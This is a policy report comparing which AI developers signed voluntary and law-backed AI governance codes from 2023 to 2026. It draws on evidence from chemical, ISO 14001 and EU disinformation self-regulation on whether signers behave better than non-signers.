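Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. A year later it signed a different EU code, and in September 2026 its chief executive signed a US accord that he had reportedly drafted himself. A company's size, lawyers and general attitude to regulation change less than the documents governments ask it to sign. Comparing one company's decisions across several instruments may therefore show which features of a document affect whether it signs.

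The table covers ten developers and seven instruments. "No" means only that a company isn't on the list of signatories, and it may not have been asked to sign. The Canada column shows the first signatories, from September 2023, and the EU transparency code column shows the list of 18 November 2026.

| Company | White House commitments (2023) | Canada's code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | EU transparency code (2026) | US testing framework (2026) | US accord (2026) |
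|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | At August meeting | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | At August meeting | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | At August meeting | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not known | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | Yes | At August meeting | Yes |
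| xAI | No | No | Yes | One chapter | No | Not known | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes, after the summit | No | No | At August meeting | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | No |

Some missing signatures mean very little. In July 2023, when the first companies made their commitments to the White House, xAI had existed publicly for about a week and Mistral for a few months. Nvidia mainly sells chips, although it also releases models. Companies also sign after the launch, as when the White House (2024) announced another signature to its 2023 commitments a year after the first.

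### The EU code on AI-generated content

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the transparency code) is also a law-backed code. It supports Article 50 of the AI Act, whose duties began on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Companies that use these systems professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The maximum fines reported by PPC Land (2026) are the same as those for developers of general-purpose models.

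The code has one section for providers and another for users, whom the Act calls deployers. A company can sign either section but can't pick individual commitments within it, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

The providers' section is very specific. For images, audio and video, signatories must attach digitally signed metadata and embed a watermark that people can't perceive. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Signatories must give the public a free tool for detecting their marks and delete submissions as soon as the check is finished. By 2 February 2027, they must make detection work across companies. Systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply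 with the marking duty.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, including 56 that had signed both. Many signatories are not AI companies. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, so the length of the list shows little about frontier developers.

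Meta is on the list, but only for the providers' section. Its head of public policy in Europe announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). The post, published on Tuesday 28 July, says Meta confirmed the decision "earlier this week". That was probably Monday 27 July, the Commission's deadline for companies that wanted to be on the first published list.

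*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) announced Google's signature four days before Meta's post. The two statements are easier to judge when compared with what the companies had said about the EU code.

| Company | On the EU code, July 2025 | On the transparency code, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused. The code creates legal uncertainties and goes far beyond the Act. | Signed. The code fits labelling work that Meta began in 2024, but too many labels could overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity. |
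| Google | Signed. The code may give Europeans quick access to AI tools, but rules on copyright, approvals and trade secrets could chill development. | Signed. The code builds on the 2025 signature and on Google's own watermark, but more complexity could harm competitiveness and confuse people. |

In 2026 the two companies have almost the same reservations. Both warn about overlapping labels and added "regulatory complexity", and both promise to work with regulators on something practical. They also made similar criticisms a year earlier, but only Google signed. These statements are better evidence of how the companies want the code applied than of whether they will sign it.

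Meta did not repeat its 2025 objections, although it could have. The Act requires that AI-generated content be marked and detectable, and a company could easily argue that a free public detector with a rule on deleting uploads goes beyond that. Meta evidently accepts some detail that the Act leaves out, at least when the detail suits its products.

Here it probably did. Meta says it has worked on labelling AI-generated content since February 2024, and it takes part in an industry group that develops a metadata standard for such labels. Its advertisers also stood to gain. More than 8 million were using its AI tools to make ads by early 2026, according to PPC Land, and those who publish deepfakes in Europe have their own duty to disclose them. A reliable mark from Meta gives them a record of where an image came from.

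Google had a further commercial interest. Massin wrote that its watermark, SynthID, already has partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple. A code that requires watermarks and detection across companies should help whichever watermark is most widely used.

Another reason to sign, according to PPC Land, is that non-signers have to satisfy different authorities in different member states. This matters less to Meta than to most companies because, since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. Meta may also have wanted goodwill in Brussels, because on 10 July the Commission had preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breached another EU law.

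Amazon did the reverse of Meta. It signed every chapter of the EU code but wasn't on the transparency code's list in November. xAI wasn't on the list either. Its objection to the EU's copyright provisions can't explain that, because the transparency code covers marking and labelling.

### The US accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. It has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and asks each company to take four steps:

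1. Adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that keep it from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems it shouldn't.
2. Give an internal team enough authority to oversee those controls and deal with the risks it finds.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

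Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

The accord has no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the fines the same companies face in the EU.

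A source familiar with the matter said Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). The dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Zuckerberg then drafted the text, according to reports collected in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Meta had lobbied over the drafts of the EU code and then refused to sign the final text, but it seems to have written the first version of this pact itself.

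The signers wanted different things from the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and wouldn't be the only thing the companies ever did. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company could sign the accord as a first step towards a law if it wanted regulation, or as a substitute for one if it didn't.

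Signing also changed little in the short term. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had accepted outside evaluation when they signed the EU code's safety chapter.

The external auditor is a bigger change for Meta. In 2025 Meta's published policy included no firm commitment to independent evaluation, and the company refused to sign the EU code, which requires such evaluation. Fourteen months later it promised the US government an external auditor. The two requirements differ a good deal, because the EU code sets terms for its evaluators, while the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor.

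The accord doesn't specify what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Another could commission a far more demanding audit and fulfil the same promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. Still, the criticism is correct about the accord's text, and a signatory that wanted an easy audit could probably get one.

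#### Who was absent

Stan reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Their reasons matter for the comparison because only a company that was asked to sign and declined has made a decision. Both had signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, so neither generally avoids voluntary promises. The accord's lack of penalties can hardly have put them off either. Two guesses are that they had no time to study a text that was only days old, or that they didn't regard themselves as frontier developers in the same sense as the six.

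Mistral and Cohere didn't sign either. Both are based outside the United States, and the accord was between an American president and American companies.

#### What has happened since

The September text set no dates. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

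- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these dates had passed when the White House published them, so the only follow-through to judge was the agreement on a timetable. Many voluntary pledges lack even a timetable, and this one lets an outsider check in January whether each company has named an auditor.

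The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, and each company sets its own standards for controls. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a firm, publishing a plan and holding one board meeting. The board commitment is the weakest, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

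Trump had also said that within days he would name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, now seems to do this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, with three vice chairs. It can call the companies to a meeting and publish their promises, but the accord gives it no power to penalise a company that misses a deadline.

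### The US testing framework

The American government also wants to test powerful models before their release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for such tests. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In earlier drafts the period was 90 days.

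The order is public, but Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The order makes testing voluntary, gives companies up to 30 days to submit a model before its release, and rules out a mandatory licence. The public doesn't know how the framework defines the models that qualify, which is one of the main things the order asked officials to settle.

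Officials went through a draft with companies in Washington on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's sources. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details before that day. It also pointed out that companies outside the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to opt in to rules they hadn't read.

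Attending a meeting is a much weaker commitment than signing, and no public list shows which companies have joined the framework. Five companies, however, already have agreements to let the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since August 2024. The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these tests. If it does, joining would change little for the five companies.

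Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. They could not learn what the framework required for another two months, yet companies that had worried about vague wording in the EU code were apparently comfortable with the American rules.

They had a practical reason to be polite. In June the government had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. A developer that declines voluntary testing can't be fined, but it still has to deal with a government that recently kept a competitor's products from customers. For a company whose income depends on new models, that could be more alarming than the chance of a European fine. Developers are therefore under pressure to agree to the testing, even though it is legally voluntary.

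### Canada's code and Shopify's refusal

In September 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. The code has no penalties and was meant to apply until Parliament passed a law on AI, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. It has six principles: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and robustness. Developers of systems for public use agree to publish information about what the systems can do, describe the types of data they trained them on, and provide a free way to detect content the systems generate.

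The first signatories included Cohere, a Canadian model developer, along with the telecommunications company Telus and the software companies BlackBerry and OpenText. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were not among them, though all six had made broadly similar promises to the White House two months earlier. It is therefore very unlikely that they objected to the content. Canada may not have pressed them to sign, or they may have seen little benefit in signing.

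On the day of the launch, Tobi Lütke wrote on X that he wouldn't support the code. Lütke is the chief executive of Shopify, which sells software for running online shops and is one of Canada's largest technology companies. He said Canada needed more builders, not more referees, and should let other countries regulate while it invited companies to come and build.

Lütke named no commitment that Shopify would have found hard to keep. Shopify doesn't develop frontier models, so most of the code's demands on developers would have affected it less than Cohere. Shopify also had no fines to fear. Lütke objected to the direction of Canadian policy, and the code was a convenient occasion to say so, particularly with an AI bill before Parliament. Joel Kaplan gave the same kind of reason when he said Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Both men could have let their companies stay off the list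 of signatories without comment, as most companies do.

The usual explanations for Meta's refusal don't apply in this case, because there was no copyright chapter, no regulator demanding documents and no risk of helping a plaintiff in a European court. A company can refuse a short, harmless text simply because its leader wants to be seen opposing regulation.

### Which features predict a signature?

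The next table lists four possible influences alongside the number of signers among the ten developers. It omits a fifth, rivals' choices, because they can't be reduced to a single entry, and the US testing framework, because its participants aren't public.

| Instrument | Legal penalties behind it | Level of detail | Copyright terms | Who asked | Signers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No | Low | No | United States | 8 |
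| Canada's code | No | Low | No | Canada | 1 |
| Seoul commitments | No | Low | No | United Kingdom and South Korea | 10 |
| EU code | Yes | High | Yes | EU | 7, and xAI for one chapter |
| EU transparency code | Yes | High | No | EU | 7 |
| US accord | No | Low | No | United States | 6 |

Penalties predict very little about whether a developer will sign. Seven developers signed each of the instruments backed by fines and only one signed Canada's code, which has none, but the fines come from the AI Act and apply to non-signers too. Meta signed one EU instrument and refused another, even though the maximum fine was the same for both.

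Penalties may matter most for promises a company expects to find difficult. This narrower version of the idea fits Meta better. Meta refused a code under which a regulator could question its evaluators, then accepted an outside auditor when nobody could penalise it for choosing a lenient one. But Meta's situation also changed in other ways between the two decisions. For example, a summer of security incidents made some promise of outside checks hard to avoid.

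Precision doesn't have a consistent effect either. Meta signed the vaguest instrument in the table and also the one with a 200-token threshold for watermarking. It objected to "legal uncertainties" in 2025, but a general dislike of uncertainty wouldn't explain why it signed an accord that leaves "auditor" undefined. A measure's requirements probably matter more than its precision. A detailed rule is easy to follow if it matches a company's existing product, and Google and Meta both had labelling systems before the transparency code existed.

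Only the EU code has copyright terms, so the table cannot separate their effect from that of the code's other unusual features. The best evidence that the terms matter is that xAI objected to them and did not sign the copyright chapter. But xAI also did not sign the Transparency chapter, or the transparency code a year later. If copyright had been its only objection, it should have signed both.

Which government asks seems to matter more. Cohere was the only developer in the table to sign in Canada, its home country. Mistral has signed both EU codes and no purely American pledge, and xAI and Nvidia signed the US accord but not the transparency code. A government can do more to help or harm companies in its own country. It also tends to invite them first, which would produce the same pattern even if companies didn't care who was asking.

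Microsoft and Amazon don't fit this explanation, because they signed the EU code and then didn't sign the accord from their own country's president. Meta doesn't fit perfectly either, since it signed the Commission's transparency code. That signature also weakens the explanation that Meta refused the EU code because it opposes European AI regulation in general. Meta may still oppose such regulation, but evidently not enough to refuse every code the Commission sponsors.

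The influence of rivals' choices is the hardest to test, because the companies tend to decide together. Six leaders signed the US accord on the same day in the same building, and Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Refusing in front of the president and five competitors would have been awkward for any of them. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and in 2025 Meta refused the EU code after OpenAI and Mistral had committed to it. The wish to keep up with competitors can be strong, but it does not always determine whether a company signs.

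### How little these cases can prove

The White House commitments, Canada's code and the Seoul commitments have the same table entries for penalties, detail and copyright, but eight of the developers signed the first, one signed the second and ten signed the third. Those three features can't explain the difference, so it must come from who asked, whom they invited, what rivals did, or something the table doesn't measure.

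There are too few cases to conclude much more. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six instruments can cover at most six of them. The table's ten rows add little, because companies watch one another and many of their decisions were not independent. The table also contains only one explicit refusal, which was of the EU code. Any feature unique to that code will therefore "predict" the refusal perfectly, including its copyright terms, its rules on severe risks, its length and its July 2025 release.

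Absences are even harder to interpret. Governments usually publish the names of the companies that signed but not those they invited, so a company that quietly declined looks the same as one that was never invited. The invitation lists for Canada's code and the US accord could help researchers tell the two apart.

A company can also change between decisions, which makes them harder to compare. Meta began releasing models without public weights between its two EU decisions, so commitments that are hard to keep for open models probably mattered less to it by 2026. xAI had become part of SpaceX by the time Musk signed the accord.

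The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for finding the right one. Meta does not refuse every instrument that is backed by fines or comes from Brussels, and Microsoft and Amazon do not sign everything their own government sponsors. Finding what does explain their decisions would require instruments that differ in only one respect. The EU code came closest, since companies could sign each chapter separately, on the same day and under the same law, but only xAI chose to sign just part of the code.

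## Do signers of voluntary codes in other industries behave better than non-signers?

Seven of the eight large AI developers signed the EU code's safety chapter and one refused, which is too few companies for a useful comparison. Voluntary programmes in other industries have hundreds or thousands of factories both inside and outside them, and the evidence is mixed. American chemical companies in their industry's own programme cut toxic emissions no faster than companies outside it. Factories certified under an international environmental standard seem to have broken the law less often than uncertified ones, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on a statistical correction.

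### How signers can look better when signing changes nothing

Companies choose whether to sign, and whatever leads them to sign may also affect how they behave. Signers may therefore have behaved differently from non-signers before anyone signed. Anyone who compares the two groups only afterwards will mistake this selection effect for a result of the code.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies. Forty are well run and have 2 serious incidents a year each, and the other 60 are careless and have 8 each. A new safety code would cost a well-run company very little, so 30 of the 40 sign it, but only 10 of the 60 careless companies do. No company changes how it operates after signing.

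| Group (invented numbers) | Well-run companies | Careless companies | Incidents per company each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 30 | 10 | (30 × 2 + 10 × 8) ÷ 40 = 3.5 |
| Non-signers | 10 | 50 | (10 × 2 + 50 × 8) ÷ 60 = 7 |

The signers have half as many incidents as the non-signers, but the code did not cause this gap. Figures from before the signing would show that it was just as large then.

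Earlier figures don't always solve the problem, however. If new equipment later halves incidents at every well-run company, whether or not it signed, the signers' average falls by 21 per cent and the non-signers' by 2 per cent, so the code again seems to have reduced incidents.

Selection bias can also make a code look less effective than it is. Companies with bad records may have the most to gain from a respectable membership, and if enough of them join, signers can behave no better than non-signers on average even though the code has improved their behavior.

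### The chemical industry's programme

The main trade association of the US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

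Companies set their own targets, much as signatories of the EU code define their own acceptable risk. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Members also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that factories must report to the US government. They weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total at each of 3,606 facilities with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

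The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox had predicted this, partly because membership gives a firm some protection after an accident, when it can argue that it was following accepted practice.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. One weakness of the study is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

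Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data up to 2001 and reached the harsher conclusion that plants owned by participating firms polluted 15.9 per cent more than equivalent plants owned by others. To correct for selection, they used factors that should influence whether a firm joins but not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as membership of the trade association before the programme existed.

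The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave an estimate of only 0.66. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own property, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

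Chemical companies could also benefit from membership without cutting their emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This fits the explanation that signing is strategic positioning.

### The ISO 14001 standard

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A certified factory has to review its environmental practices, adopt a plan for managing them and decide who is responsible for what. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or complies better with the law. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and the audits recur every year.

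Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a raw difference of about four days a year.

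Potoski and Prakash then corrected for selection by estimating how likely each facility was to seek certification, given its size, emissions, inspections and earlier violations, and adjusting the comparison for that likelihood. The estimated benefit grew to about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. This implies that without certification, these facilities would have been out of compliance nearly a fifth of the time, much more than the average factory.

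The conclusion depends mostly on the correction, which relies partly on the assumption that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it joins. This is debatable because a dirtier factory may find the rules harder to follow. However, the result held without the assumption and under several other statistical models.

Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, disagree about whether certified facilities pollute less. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski concluded that on average they do. But *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, which followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years, found no statistically significant differences after accounting for improvements made before adoption. Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020), in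 *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, called the earlier findings "scattered and inconclusive".

### Do audits and sanctions explain the difference?

The usual explanation for the two results is that ISO 14001 had outside audits and Responsible Care did not. Potoski and Prakash suggested this, and the managers and regulators they interviewed said repeatedly that audits discouraged shirking. King and Lenox put more weight on sanctions. They thought a code needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who can investigate a firm and have no stake in protecting it.

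The chemical industry's Responsible Care program made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed a direct test of its effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they make it unlikely that audits alone explain why ISO 14001 did better.

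Sanctions don't clearly explain the difference either, since Potoski and Prakash noted that ISO 14001 seemed to have no way to punish members who broke its rules. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Potoski and Prakash counted breaches of the law, including breaches of procedural requirements in a factory's permit. A management system that reminds staff of deadlines could prevent many such breaches without reducing pollution.

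| Study | Programme and sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care, 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Responsible Care, 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9% higher for members |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Responsible Care, 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
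| Vidovic and colleagues | Responsible Care, 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Toxic emissions | No discernible effect of certification |
| Li and colleagues | Responsible Care, 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Accidents | No significant effect of certification |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001, 3,709 facilities, 2000–2001 | Time out of legal compliance | About 7 percentage points less |

The American nuclear industry had inspections and a regulator with the power to act on them. After the Three Mile Island accident, its operators formed an institute to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, whose research led him to credit the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. This is only one case, and the industry had few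 operators and little competition between them.

### Regulating oneself to prevent a law

A company may also restrain itself so that politicians don't regulate it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies do this to discourage political action, much as an established business discourages a new competitor.

In an invented example, a strict pollution law would be worth EUR 100 million to the public, and campaigners would have to spend EUR 30 million to get it passed. If companies voluntarily make pollution cuts worth EUR 75 million, the law would add only EUR 25 million, less than the campaign would cost. The public gets most of the benefit without paying for a campaign, and the companies avoid the last cuts, which are usually the most expensive.

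Under the theory that firms regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, self-regulation produces real improvements that last only as long as the threat of regulation does. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced toxic releases when this threat rose. They measured the threat by growth in conservation group membership, which makes the evidence indirect, because that growth might also reflect customers' demand for cleaner products.

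If the theory is right, comparing signers with non-signers can miss much of a code's effect, because both face the threat of a law. Toxic emissions from the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to the companies outside it.

Signing the EU code couldn't prevent the AI Act, which was already in force, though a developer might have hoped it would discourage stricter rules later. The theory fits the 2026 White House accord better, because the accord's text mentions a possible later law.

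### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the closest precedent for the EU code on AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft signed it and at least one of the EU's AI codes, and it also became a way to show compliance with a law. Online platforms, advertisers and others first agreed on the disinformation code in 2018. After the European Commission found shortcomings, the signatories wrote a stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept. Thirty-four organisations signed in June 2022, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the code's Transparency Centre.

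Twitter, now X, left the EU's disinformation code at the end of May 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that fighting disinformation would soon be a legal obligation anyway, referring to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. X remained subject to EU law after leaving, and the Commission later fined it EUR 120 million for breaching transparency rules. The US government is supporting a challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

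#### What the platforms dropped

The code was due to become a formal code of conduct under the DSA in 2025, after which independent auditors would check each year whether the large platforms kept their commitments. Before then, in January 2025, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025) compared these with the lists from 2022 and found that the average number of measures per service had fallen 31 per cent, from about 77 to 53.

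| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |

The cuts were deepest in the measures that cost money or gave outsiders access. Support for fact-checkers fell by 64 per cent and support for researchers by 52 per cent, but participation in the code's permanent task force fell by only 5 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of signatories grew to 42, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025), which made it a misleading measure of the code's strength.

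Some of the platforms' reasons for dropping measures were better than others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they don't allow such advertising. That is a fair reason, although Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban also needs enforcement that outsiders can check. LinkedIn said that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation as a high risk. LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures for users. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on condition that its competitors did the same.

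The timing suggests the coming audits made companies more careful about what they promised. Politics may have contributed too, since Donald Trump returned to office the same week and his administration was hostile to EU rules on online content. Meta, however, had just announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and still cut its commitments less than Google or Microsoft did.

The Commission endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. The Commission says that full adherence by a large platform may now count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the DSA. According to Democracy Reporting International, a platform that stays out has to show that its own measures work at least as well.

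#### Did the signatories comply?

Before the code's conversion, platforms kept their commitments only in part. Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park reviewed the platforms' reports in a 2024 study cited by Democracy Reporting International, and found significant gaps in the information. In December 2024, a network of European fact-checkers concluded that most platforms had failed to show they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively. Fact-checkers depend on platforms for funding, so they had an interest in the conclusion, and Democracy Reporting International is itself a signatory. But these criticisms rest largely on the platforms' own documents.

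The first reports since the code's conversion cover July to December 2025 (European Commission, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026). Platforms have also published their 2026 risk assessments and outside audits under the DSA. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as lengthy and often hard to understand.

None of this establishes whether signers did more against disinformation than X, because the assessments compare platforms with their own promises and the comparison group contains only X.

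### What carries over to AI developers

The platforms' record on the disinformation code is a reason to watch what AI developers do when the EU code on AI comes up for revision. The platforms knew in 2022 that their code was meant to gain legal force, yet many withdrew from measures when it was about to do so. AI developers will face a similar choice over the updated text, but they would find it harder to retreat quietly because they can't drop individual measures.

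The evidence on audits is more encouraging for the EU code than for the White House accord. The EU code combines outside evaluation with a regulator that can investigate and fine, as the nuclear industry's arrangement did. The accord requires an auditor but has no penalties, so it more closely resembles Responsible Care after 2005. The AI Office would still have to use its powers, and inspecting new AI models every few months is harder than inspecting a fixed number of reactors.

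Researchers will find it much harder to measure results in AI. The chemical studies depended on a public register of emissions that covered both members and non-members, and AI has no equivalent for the risks that matter most. King and Lenox did not measure accidents because accidents were too rare to judge a single firm by, and AI catastrophes would be far rarer. Researchers will probably have to count documents and tests instead, which could improve without making models any safer.

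The small number of companies is an even greater obstacle. Potoski and Prakash needed thousands of facilities to detect a benefit of 7 percentage points, and even then the margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate. With eight large developers, an effect of that size would be undetectable. Comparing each developer with its own past behavior is more practical, but testing methods are improving across the whole industry, so a signatory might have made the same progress without the code.

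## Did AI developers keep the voluntary promises they made in 2023 and 2024?

The largest developers have published evidence for most of what they promised the White House in 2023, but the average signatory has done so for only about half. Twelve of the twenty signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments published the safety framework they had promised, six published nothing, and several of the twelve later loosened theirs. The companies faced no penalty for breaking any of these promises, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own documents.

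### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

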